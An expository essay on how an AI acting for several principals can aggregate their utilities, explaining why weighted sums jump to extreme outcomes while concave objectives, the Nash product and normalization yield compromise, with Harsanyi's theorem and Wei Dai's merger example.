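# When one AI maximizes a weighted sum of several people's utilities: extreme outcomes and the objectives that produce compromise

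## One AI, several principals and the outcomes it can reach

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what several people want into one decision. Economists and philosophers have studied it mainly for voters and governments, but it also arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts for more than one person or group, called its principals. When the principals want different things, the AI needs a rule for weighing one principal's gain against another's loss. A common rule fixes a weight for each principal in advance and has the AI maximize the weighted sum of their utilities, which are numbers that represent their preferences. An AI that follows this rule will often give one principal everything, and a small change in the weights can then give everything to another. Other rules lead the AI to compromise. The best known, which goes back to work the mathematician John Nash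 published in 1950, has the AI maximize the product of the principals' gains.

AI assistants in offices already face this problem. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a chief executive who tells the company's AI to halt development of a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. They define the AI's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights set by someone outside the system. The AI can choose only among actions that the rules on authority and privacy allow. They fix the weights from the start in their tests and leave the general question of how an assistant should aggregate preferences to later work. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) also consider companies or states that build an AI together and must agree beforehand how much it will favor each of them.

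Each principal could instead have a separate AI, and the AIs could settle conflicts among themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where users compete for something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. One agent serving everybody did better for the group in all four of the environments the researchers built. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent reached 64% of the best attainable value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30%. Some teams overtook the single agent once the researchers added a leader or stricter instructions. In the budget scenarios, "better for the group" meant a higher total value of finished jobs, so the researchers had already decided how much each user's job counted. They measured separately how evenly the users fared.

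### Utilities and their arbitrary scale

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal prefers. An AI that has to act under uncertainty needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because it must also know which gambles the principal would take. Those preferences between gambles determine how far apart the numbers should be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses holidays to show how utilities can be measured. Suppose Alice prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how much she values Bangkok by finding the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, then Bangkok's utility must equal the lottery's, which is 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1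 = 3/4. The utility of any gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a function of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it (continuity). If two gambles share a component, that component doesn't affect which gamble the person prefers (independence). People break the independence condition, sometimes without seeming unreasonable, so a utility function is an idealization of a real principal. Nearly all the arguments about AI and aggregation start from this idealization.

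Alice's utilities didn't have to run from 0 to 1, because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each old utility u becomes 4u + 1, and the new numbers describe the same preferences over the same gambles. More generally, Nash noted in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that if u is a utility function for someone, so is au + b for any positive a and any b.

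This is harmless for one person, but two people's utilities have no meaningful total until somebody supplies a conversion rate. Suppose Bob ranks the three cities as Alice does and also accepts the lottery at 3/4, and the AI has one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to give out. If both principals' utilities are on the scale from 0 to 1, the total is 1.75 whichever of them goes to Cardiff. If Alice's are put on the scale from 1 to 5 and Bob's stay the same, sending Alice to Cardiff gives 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 and sending Bob there gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the totals are no longer tied even though nobody's preferences have changed.

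Giving Alice a weight of 1/4 brings the tie back, with a total of 2 either way. So a weight in a weighted sum does two jobs at once. It undoes an arbitrary choice of unit, and it expresses how much the principal is to count, and one cannot tell from the weight alone how much of it is doing which. (The 1 added to all of Alice's numbers never mattered, since it raises both totals equally.)

The AI cannot learn the right conversion rate from Alice's and Bob's preferences over outcomes and gambles, however complete. Alice might love Cardiff while Bob finds it only the least bad option, and they could still rank every lottery in the same way. The rate has to come from a further assumption about what makes one person's gain as large as another's, which social choice theorists call unit comparability. Under this assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry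 explains, one may shift each person's zero point separately but must multiply everyone's utilities by the same number, so the sum of utilities ranks outcomes consistently. Without any comparison between people, the extra information in cardinal utilities helps little. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any method of combining rankings that meets a short list of mild-looking conditions, still applies.

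In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) claim that every theory of compromise needs such comparisons between people, and they propose a way to make them. They score an option for each person by the share of all possible options that the person likes no more than that one. This method is workable, but the score depends on how one measures the space of options, so a different measure can give a different compromise. Their general claim seems too strong if it means that someone must set a conversion rate between people's utilities beforehand, because maximizing Nash's product doesn't require one.

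### The feasible set and its frontier

Each option open to the AI gives the two principals, Alice and Bob, utilities u1 and u2, so it can be plotted as the point (u1, u2) on a plane. The feasible set is the set of all points the AI could bring about.

Lotteries let the AI reach points between its options. If it picks one option with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, each principal's utility is p times their utility from the first option plus (1 − p) times their utility from the second. As p runs from 0 to 1, the resulting point moves along the straight line between the two options. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, so the feasible set is convex if the AI may randomize. Critch and Russell get the same result for an AI that makes long sequences of decisions, which only needs to randomize once, at the outset, among complete plans of action.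 In their model the feasible set is then a polygon, or the higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more than two principals.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. The Pareto optimal points form the frontier, the upper right edge of the feasible set. It is hard to think of a reason for an AI to choose an outcome below the frontier, because it could make at least one principal better off without hurting the others. But Pareto optimality doesn't help the AI choose among points on the frontier. An outcome that gives Alice everything and Bob nothing is Pareto optimal as long as any change would make Alice worse off.

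Two small examples will serve for most of what follows.

In the division example, the AI splits 100 units of a resource between Alice and Bob, and each has utility equal to the number of units received. If Alice gets x units and Bob gets the rest, their utilities are (x, 100 − x). The frontier is the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and every split that hands out all the units is on it. Lotteries add no new points. Tossing a coin for all 100 units gives Alice and Bob expected utilities of (50, 50), the same point as an even split, although one of them has nothing after the toss.

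The AI chooses among three options, or any lottery over them: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.55, 0.55), where the first number is Alice's utility and the second is Bob's. A is Alice's favorite and worthless to Bob, B is the reverse, and C gives each of them slightly more than half of their maximum utility. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer C to the toss.

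No lottery that gives both A and B some chance is Pareto optimal in the menu. If the AI moves a probability of 0.1 from A and 0.1 from B to C, Alice and Bob each lose 0.1 from their favorite and gain 0.11 from C. The same holds for equal shifts of any size, so an efficient AI will never randomize between the two favorites while C is available. The feasible set is a triangle whose frontier runs from A to C to B, with a kink at C.

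The division and the menu differ in the rate at which the AI can exchange one principal's utility for the other's. On a straight frontier the rate is constant. In the division, each unit taken from Alice gives Bob one, whether she has 100 or 10. In the menu, moving from A toward C gives Bob about 1.22 for every 1 Alice loses, but moving from C toward B gives him about 0.82. On a smoothly curved frontier the rate worsens continuously. Suppose that in the division Alice and Bob each had utility equal to the square root of the units received. Giving Bob his first unit would raise his utility from 0 to 1 and lower Alice's from 10 to about 9.95. Giving him the last unit would raise his utility by about 0.05 and lower Alice's by 1. The frontier would be a quarter circle, with the even split at about (7.07, 7.07). A coin toss for everything would be well inside it, at (5, 5).

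Critch and Russell's own example has this shape too. Alice and Bob each get utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. The second half is worth less than the first, so splitting the cake gives them 20 each, more than the 15 each would expect from a coin toss for all of it. This comparison also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on the probabilities. If Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, they can agree that Alice gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green, and each will expect 27. No arrangement offers both of them that much when they share beliefs, as they do in the division and the menu.

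When utilities are built from gambles, whether a frontier is curved does not depend on the choice of zero and unit, because changing them only multiplies each utility by a constant and adds a constant, which keeps straight lines straight. The curve can disappear if we keep only each person's ranking of the options. Echenique and Núñez imagine two Roman consuls, Caesar and Bibulus, choosing a policy x between 0 and 1, with utilities 1 − x and √x. The frontier is curved, and raising Caesar's utility from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's by about 0.45. On Echenique and Núñez's common scale, the utilities become 1 − x and x, and the frontier is straight. This conversion squares Bibulus's utility, which preserves his ranking of the policies but changes which gambles he would accept.

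### From the frontier to a choice

An aggregator is a function F(u1, u2) that turns the principals' utilities into a single number, and the AI chooses the feasible point where that number is highest. The weighted sum is the aggregator

F(u1, u2) = w1·u1 + w2·u2,

with the weights w1 and w2 fixed before the AI sees its options. It values one more unit of Alice's utility at w1 whether she is already well off or has nothing.

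A concave aggregator values a gain less the better off its recipient already is. The underlying notion is that of a concave function, one whose graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, f is concave if

f(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≥ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y)

for any x and y and any t between 0 and 1. A straight line meets the condition with equality, so a weighted sum is concave in the textbook sense; "concave aggregator" here means one that actually bends. A simple way to make one is to apply the same bending function to each utility and add the results. What philosophers call prioritarianism does this, with sums such as √u1 + √u2 that give extra weight to those who have less.

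C on the menu and the even split in the division are both Pareto optimal, but so are A and giving Bob 100 units. Whether the AI chooses the compromise therefore depends on its objective. A weighted sum is highest at C only for a range of weights, and no weights make the even split the only best choice. The Nash product, measured from a baseline where neither person gets anything, is highest at C in the first case and at the even split in the second.

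An objective needs some curvature to single out a point in the middle, and that curvature can come from the principals' own utilities or from how the AI combines them. In the division between Alice and Bob, if both have square-root utilities and the AI adds them up, it maximizes √x + √(100 − x), which is highest at the even split. If their utilities are proportional to units and the AI takes the square roots itself, it maximizes the same expression. But Alice's own preferences differ between the two cases. With square-root utility, she would rather have 50 units for certain than toss a coin for 100. With proportional utility, she is indifferent between the two, and the preference for an even split comes only from the AI's objective.

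If the AI applies a concave function to each person's utility before summing, its choice depends on where each utility scale has its zero, which makes no difference under a weighted sum. Suppose 100 is added to Alice's utility in the division, which leaves her preferences unchanged. An AI that maximizes the sum of square roots now maximizes √(100 + x) + √(100 − x), where x is Alice's share. This is highest at x = 0, so Bob gets all 100 units. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of prioritarianism requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit, and Nash measured each person's gains from what they would have without an agreement.

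## Why a weighted sum ends at an extreme point

A weighted sum doesn't require a meaningful zero for each person's utility, but it limits which outcomes the AI can choose. For any weights, at least one of the points that maximize the sum is an extreme point of the feasible set, meaning a point that is not a mixture of other feasible points. For nearly all weights, it is the only point that maximizes the sum. When the frontier is a straight line, the only extreme points on it are its two ends, where one principal may have everything.

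For fixed weights, the score of a point (u1, u2) is w1·u1 + w2·u2. Points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores are parallel. Raising the score moves the line outward until it reaches the last position where it still touches the feasible set. This position exists if the set is bounded and includes its edge, as it does in all the examples here. The best points are those where the line touches the set in that position. Because the set is convex, they form either a single point or a line segment.

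Let E be that single point, or one end of the segment. Suppose E were a mixture of two other feasible points, P and Q. Its score would be the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities. Since E has the maximum score and neither P nor Q can exceed it, both must equal it. P and Q would then both be best points, with E between them. This is impossible, because E is either the only best point or an end of the segment of best points. So E is not a mixture of other feasible points, which makes it an extreme point. With three or more principals, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the best points can form a flat face. By the same reasoning, the corners of this face are extreme points of the whole set.

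When the list of options is finite, a lottery's score is an average of the scores of the options it might select. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so choosing at random never scores higher than choosing the best single option.

An extreme point is not necessarily a lopsided outcome. Option C on the menu is an extreme point, and so is every point on the quarter circle that their square-root utilities produced. The shape of the frontier and the weights determine whether the AI ends up at a compromise.

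### Splitting 100 units

If Alice gets x of the 100 units and Bob gets the rest, the score is

w1·x + w2·(100 − x) = 100·w2 + (w1 − w2)·x.

Moving one unit from Bob to Alice changes the score by w1 − w2, no matter how many she already has. The AI therefore gives all 100 units to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split has the same score.

Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 thus have the same effect as weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would leave Bob with nothing, even if the person who set them thought Alice's claim was only somewhat stronger and expected a split of roughly 60 to 40. Lotteries do not help either. If the AI awards a single painting to Alice with probability p and otherwise to Bob, the expected utilities are p and 1 − p. The frontier is the same straight line, so no weights make a coin toss better than both outright awards.

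Equal weights allow an even split, but they give the AI no reason to choose it over any other. A small loss can also break the tie. If 1% of what the AI sends Bob is lost on the way and the weights are still equal, a unit sent to Alice adds slightly more to the score than a unit sent to Bob, so the AI gives her all 100.

Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, work through the same straight frontier and prove that such ties are rare in general. For any set of options, almost every choice of positive weights selects at most one combination of utilities. With two principals, the exceptions occur at no more than countably many ratios between the weights. In the division, the only exception is the ratio 1, and a compromise can be selected only at that ratio. They warn that a mathematically negligible exception may still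 matter to someone who needs those middle points.

### How outcomes jump

On the menu of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.55, 0.55), let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. Then A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.55 whatever w is. C wins only if w and 1 − w are both below 0.55, so Alice's weight must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Alice's weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | AI's choice | Bob's utility |
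|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | C | 0.55 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 | C | 0.55 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | A | 0 |

Raising Alice's weight from 0.46 to 0.54 changes nothing for either person. Raising it from 0.54 to 0.56 switches the AI's choice from C to A and leaves Bob with nothing, though the best available score rises only from 0.55 to 0.56. Suppose the right weight for Alice is 0.54 and the AI uses 0.56 by mistake. It picks A, which scores 0.54 under the right weights, instead of C, which scores 0.55. The mistake lowers the weighted sum by only 0.01, but Bob loses everything he would have had.

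The outcome jumps because the AI can exchange one principal's utility for the other's at a constant rate along each flat stretch. Starting from Alice's favorite, moving toward Bob's increases the weighted sum as long as Bob gains more than w1/w2 for every 1 that Alice loses. Since the rate is constant, the AI goes either all the way along a flat stretch or nowhere. Every ratio of weights between the menu's two rates, 0.82 and 1.22, leads to C, and once w1/w2 rises above 1.22 the AI switches from C to A in one step. The frontier of Critch and Russell's polygon consists only of flat stretches and the corners where they meet, so as the weights change, the outcome either stays where it is or jumps to another corner.

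A weight also includes a conversion rate between two people's units, so an error in that rate can cause the same jump. If Alice and Bob have equal weights but all of Alice's utilities on the menu are overstated by 25%, A scores 0.625 and C about 0.619, so the AI picks A.

Jumps can also give people bad incentives. Suppose Alice and Bob pool 51 and 49 units of a resource that each values linearly, and the AI weights their utilities by how much they contributed. Alice gets the whole pool, so Bob would have done better to stay out. Now suppose that, before pooling, Alice can make a deal that gains her 1 unit and Bob 4. Bob would then contribute 53 units to her 52 and get everything, so Alice should turn the deal down even though it would make both of them richer before pooling.

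### When the sum leads to a compromise

The picture changes if the principals themselves get less and less out of each further unit. Let each have utility x^a from x units, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 1/2 this is the square root, and with a = 1 it is the linear case again. The AI maximizes

w1·x^a + w2·(100 − x)^a.

At the best split, moving a sliver of the resource from one person to the other leaves the total unchanged. So the last sliver must add as much through Alice as through Bob:

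w1·a·x^(a−1) = w2·a·(100 − x)^(a−1).

Canceling a and collecting the shares on one side gives (x/(100 − x))^(1−a) = w1/w2, and therefore

x/(100 − x) = (w1/w2)^(1/(1−a)).

The ratio of the shares is the ratio of the weights raised to the power 1/(1 − a). For square-root utilities (a = 0.5), that power is 2. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5, so the shares have a ratio of 2.25 and Alice gets 69% of the resource. Bob's 31 units give him about 55% of the utility he would get from all 100, so the outcome is a compromise. For a = 0.9, the power is 10 and the shares have a ratio of about 58. Alice gets 98% of the resource, and Bob gets less than 3% of his maximum utility.

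The table shows Alice's share of the resource for several degrees of curvature.

| Utility from x units | Alice's weight 0.51 | Alice's weight 0.6 | Alice's weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| x^0.75 | 54% | 84% | 99.6% |
| x^0.9 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| x^0.99 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| x | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As utilities get closer to linear, the split gradually approaches all-or-nothing, so even slightly curved utilities produce a nearly extreme outcome. Someone with utility x^0.9, for example, values 50 units about 54% as much as 100. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that curvature is enough to ensure that Bob gets something, but not much. People disagree about how curved real principals' utilities are, and about whether giving one principal everything is a fault when utilities are linear.

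With power functions like these, Bob always gets something, because his first sliver of the resource is worth enough to outweigh any difference in weights. On other curved frontiers, he may get nothing. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) finds the best point on each of two frontiers with known formulas for 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99. Both axes measure quantities to be minimized, as when an engineer trades an aircraft's mass against its drag, so the frontiers are upside down compared with the ones described here. On the frontier whose curve allows compromise, the weighted sum reaches points in the middle, but a large share of the weights lead to the ends. According to Frommann's formula, the exchange rate along this frontier runs only from 1/3 to 8/3. Any ratio of weights outside that range leads to an endpoint, which works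 out to 52 of the 99 weights.

The AI's objective can also be curved. Klemenc and Scagliotti keep the frontier straight but penalize each party's shortfall from its best possible result, raised to a power p greater than 1. The ratio of the parties' shares is then (w1/w2)^(1/(p−1)). With p = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60–40 split.

### Several goods

Even with linear utilities, a weighted sum can lead to a compromise if the principals want different things. Suppose the AI distributes several goods, and each principal's utility is the sum of the values they place on the goods they receive. The AI can then allocate each good separately. Giving Alice a unit of a good adds w1 times her value for it to the weighted sum, and giving it to Bob adds w2 times his. Unless these amounts are equal, all of that good goes to whoever would add more.

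If Alice values ten goods at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and Bob values the same goods at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, either of them would get a utility of 55 from having all ten. At equal weights, each gets their five favorites and a utility of 40, or 73% of the maximum. At weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, Alice gets six goods and a utility of 45, and Bob gets four and a utility of 34. Alice gets all ten only when her weight exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. As the weights change, the outcome still moves in jumps, but each jump transfers only one good.

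This frontier has ten short flat stretches, whereas the frontier for dividing a single resource has one long one. The frontier comes closer to a smooth curve as the number of goods grows and as the principals differ more in how they rank them. If Alice and Bob value all ten goods in the same proportions, the goods behave like a single resource, and the principal with the higher weighted value again gets everything.

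### Compromises that no weights can reach

So far the AI could randomize, which makes the feasible set convex. Now suppose it has to choose a single option, and a slightly worse compromise, D = (0.45, 0.45), replaces C. D is still Pareto optimal, because A would be worse for Bob and B would be worse for Alice. But the AI will never choose D, because D scores 0.45 at any weights, while A scores w and B scores 1 − w, and one of those is always at least 0.5.

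No positive weights can make D the highest-scoring option, because D lies below the straight line from A to B. Some point on that line is better than D for both principals, so it has a higher score whatever the weights. That point's score is a weighted average of the scores of A and B, so at least one of them must also score higher than D. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains this limitation geometrically, though optimization specialists already knew it well. Engineers often try many different weights to map a whole frontier, but this finds points on every part of it only if the frontier bulges outward. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, would call A and B "supported" points and D an "unsupported" one.

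Frommann's other frontier bends inward along its whole length. Its balanced point gives each side a cost of about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its weighted cost is also about 0.56, whatever the weights. For any weights, at least one endpoint has a weighted cost of 0.5 or less. Minimizing the weighted cost therefore led to an endpoint at all 99 weights tested, with an abrupt switch from one endpoint to the other.

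*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out two standard theorems about weighted sums for engineering design. If all the weights are positive, the point with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto optimal. Conversely, if the feasible set is convex, then for every Pareto optimal point there are some weights, one of them possibly zero, under which no other point scores higher. Randomizing makes an AI's feasible set convex, so for any point on its frontier, some weights make that point optimal, though other points may tie with it. In the division, the weights that make the even split optimal give every other split the same score.

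An AI that may randomize has little reason to choose D, because a coin toss between A and B gives both Alice and Bob a higher expected utility. But the toss leaves one of them with nothing, whereas D guarantees each of them 0.45.

### Merging a paperclip AI with a staple AI

Straight frontiers and useless middle options both came up in an early discussion of AI. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list message, the computer engineer Wei Dai considered two AIs that want to cooperate. They could trade, but they would have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they would miss some good deals because neither knows everything about the other. They might do better to build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities and hand over everything they own to it. They would need to check only once, while building it, that it had the agreed objective. Dai thought any society of AIs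 might end up merging into a single one in this way.

Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai described a case where the plan fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another AI has the same utility function for staples. They cannot both reach 60%, but both could end up with 0, for instance by fighting a ruinous war. Dividing the universe equally would also give both AIs 0, the lowest possible utility, because 50% is below the threshold.

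Suppose the merged AI gives both goals equal weight and has a 90% chance of success if it goes for paperclips and an 89% chance if it goes for staples. It will pursue only paperclips. The staple AI's expected utility from the merger is then 0, and if it knew these chances beforehand it would refuse to merge. Raising the weight on staples slightly would make the merged AI pursue only staples, leaving the paperclip AI with 0 instead. In Dai's view, both AIs could accept something close to an even chance for each goal. This assumes they are about equally strong; an AI that expected to win a war with a probability of 0.3 might accept anything better than 0.3. But a lottery between the two goals gives expected utilities on the straight line between (0.90, 0) and (0, 0.89), and its weighted sum is never higher than that of the better endpoint.

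Dai traced the problem to standard decision theory, under which no agent can prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes. Two AIs that obey the theory might refuse to merge unless the resulting AI violates it, and Dai concluded that the theory, made for individuals, was inadequate for agents that represent groups. The example doesn't require this conclusion, because the two AIs could toss a coin first and then build an ordinary maximizer of the winner's utility, although the loser would have to stand by the result. The example does establish that one of the parties would be foolish to join if the weights stay fixed and nobody tosses a coin.

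### Rescaling utilities before adding them

Part of the problem seems to come from units. If Alice's utilities are large only because of the scale used, the AI will favor her too often, so perhaps it should first put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Range normalization sets each principal's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Variance normalization rescales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across the options.

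Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judged these methods by whether they give everybody "equal say". They wrote mostly about a person unsure which moral theory is right, but meant their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. They reject range normalization because it depends only on the two extremes. Their example is Sophie, who gives 1% credence to a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. With the ranges equalized, a single lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost certain that she should. In the same way, a principal who sorts all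 options into acceptable and unacceptable would have far more influence than one who sees mostly small differences and a few rare extremes.

Their case for variance starts from a principal who is indifferent among all options and so has no effect on which one maximizes the sum. They treat a utility function as a point with one coordinate for each option, and measure a principal's say by the distance from their utility function to the nearest indifferent one. With ordinary straight-line distance, principals have equal say when their utility functions have equal variance. They grant that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, and other definitions favor equalizing the range or the average distance from the median. They also reach variance by a separate argument, which measures a theory's say by how much a tiny increase in its weight is expected to improve decisions, as judged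 by that theory.

Rescaling the utilities can help a great deal when the frontier is curved. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between Alice and Bob, and Alice's utility is the number of units she gets, while Bob's is the square root of his. If the AI simply adds these utilities, Bob gets a quarter of one unit and Alice gets the other 99.75, largely because her scale goes up to 100 and his only to 10. If it first equalizes their ranges, Bob gets 25 units. If it instead equalizes their variances, counting all splits as equally likely, he gets 37.5. Both results are compromises, and neither depends on the utilities' original scales.

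Normalizing the utilities does not make the AI favor a compromise when the frontier is straight. If both utilities are linear in the 100 units, Bob's utility function over the splits mirrors Alice's, so the two have equal ranges and equal variances. After normalizing, every split has the same total. If the AI then gives Alice slightly more weight for some other reason, she gets all 100 units. No method of rescaling could do better, because rescaling multiplies each principal's utility by a positive number, which is another way of choosing weights, and the proof at the start of this section holds for all weights.

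Rescaling also creates a new problem if the AI does it again for every decision, because adding an option that nobody wants can change its choice. On the original menu, range normalization leaves the weights equal and the AI chooses C. Adding a fourth option Z = (−1, 0), which is terrible for Alice and worthless to Bob, doubles Alice's range, so the AI has to halve her utilities. A now totals 1, C totals 1.325 and B totals 1.5, so the AI switches from the compromise to Bob's favorite. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method of this kind can lead to cycles, where the AI picks one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

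They prefer to normalize once, over all the decisions that might come up. This also allows a decision to matter more to one principal than to another, though they concede that it would often be unclear how to do the calculation. In the 100-unit example, a tie would then remain only by coincidence. If the units matter slightly more to Alice than to Bob, relative to everything else each might have at stake, she gets all 100.

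## Harsanyi's case for the weighted sum, and whether extreme outcomes are a fault

Since rescaling doesn't help when the frontier is straight, it is tempting to give up on weighted sums. The main argument against doing so is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved about a moral observer who judges on behalf of a society. With an AI in the observer's place, the theorem has three conditions:

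- Each principal's preferences between gambles obey the expected-utility axioms, the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- The AI's preferences between gambles obey them too.
- If every principal is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI.

When all three hold, the AI's utility function must have the form

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + b,

where the w's are fixed weights and the constant b has no effect on choices.

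The third condition covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, so the AI must respect the principals' preferences ex ante, before the outcome of a gamble is known. In the division of 100 units, this rules out a preference for compromise. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100, so the AI must be indifferent too. An AI that obeys the axioms never values a lottery above its best prize, so it cannot prefer the even split both to giving Alice everything and to giving Bob everything.

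### The proof for two principals

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem mostly with coin tosses. Let Alice's and Bob's utilities each run from 0 to 1, and suppose for now that the AI can combine any utility for Alice with any utility for Bob. Write W(a, b) for the AI's utility when Alice has a and Bob has b. The AI's utility depends only on a and b, because Alice and Bob are both indifferent between outcomes that give them the same utilities. Set W(0, 0) = 0.

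Now compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Alice a and Bob b, and tails gives them both 0. In the second, heads gives Alice a and Bob 0, and tails gives Alice 0 and Bob b. Alice has an even chance of a or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Since neither of them cares which toss takes place, the AI can't care either:

½·W(a, b) + ½·W(0, 0) = ½·W(a, 0) + ½·W(0, b).

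With W(0, 0) = 0, this gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

The other step keeps Bob at 0. Alice is indifferent between having a for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 0 either way, so the AI is indifferent too, and W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1). If w1 stands for W(1, 0) and w2 for W(0, 1), then

W(a, b) = w1·a + w2·b.

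Alice and Bob win or lose together in the first toss, while in the second toss one of them always ends up with nothing. An observer who dislikes inequality might prefer the first toss, but the third condition rules out that preference because Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two.

Harsanyi also needed to assume that the AI can combine the principals' outcomes freely, although he did not state this at first. The assumption fails in the division because Alice's gain is Bob's loss. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem still holds without it, but the proof is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique. For instance, when the AI hands out all 100 units, only the difference between the weights matters, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank the splits the same way as 1.6 and 1.4.

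The three conditions also allow an AI that works against Bob by maximizing u1 − u2. d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, rule this out with a stronger condition that makes all the weights positive: the AI must prefer one gamble to another if the first is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

A blog post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a single AI that serves everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.) The post starts from a condition that is hard to reject, that if every person prefers one gamble to another, so does the AI. Harsanyi's condition, that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody is, follows from this one as long as there are two options, good and bad,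 such that everybody prefers the good one. Suppose everybody is indifferent between gambles P and Q. Mixing a tiny chance of the good option into P and an equal chance of the bad option into Q makes everybody prefer the altered P. The AI must prefer it too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it cannot prefer Q to P. The same argument with P and Q swapped shows that it cannot prefer P to Q, so it is indifferent between them.

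The post concludes that an expected-utility maximizer with any other objective will sometimes choose something that everybody it serves considers worse. Suppose an AI can choose either D = (0.45, 0.45) or a coin toss between A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). If it adds up the square roots of the final utilities, it scores D at about 1.34 and the toss at 1, so it chooses D. But the toss gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both prefer it.

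### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. In the proof, w1 is W(1, 0), the value the AI puts on Alice having her best outcome and Bob his worst. Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine that number, so whoever designs the AI has to choose it. An AI with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 meets every condition, including the stronger one.

Amartya Sen objected in 1986 that the weights may also depend on the utility functions being added. Harsanyi took one collection of utility functions as given, and his conditions allow the weights to change if Bob changes his mind about some outcome. Range normalization, for example, bases the weights on how good each principal's best option is and how bad their worst is, yet for any given set of utilities the AI still maximizes a weighted sum. Sen held that a real derivation of utilitarianism would need weights that don't depend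 on the utilities, and in particular equal weights.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this part of the objection. He considers a rule that ranks gambles for the AI given any collection of the principals' utility functions. He adds the condition that the AI's ranking of two gambles depends only on the principals' utilities for those two. The same weights must then apply to every collection. Range normalization violates this condition, since adding the unwanted option Z to the menu reversed the AI's ranking of B and C. D'Aspremont and Mongin show that the weights must be equal if it also makes no difference which principal has which utility function.

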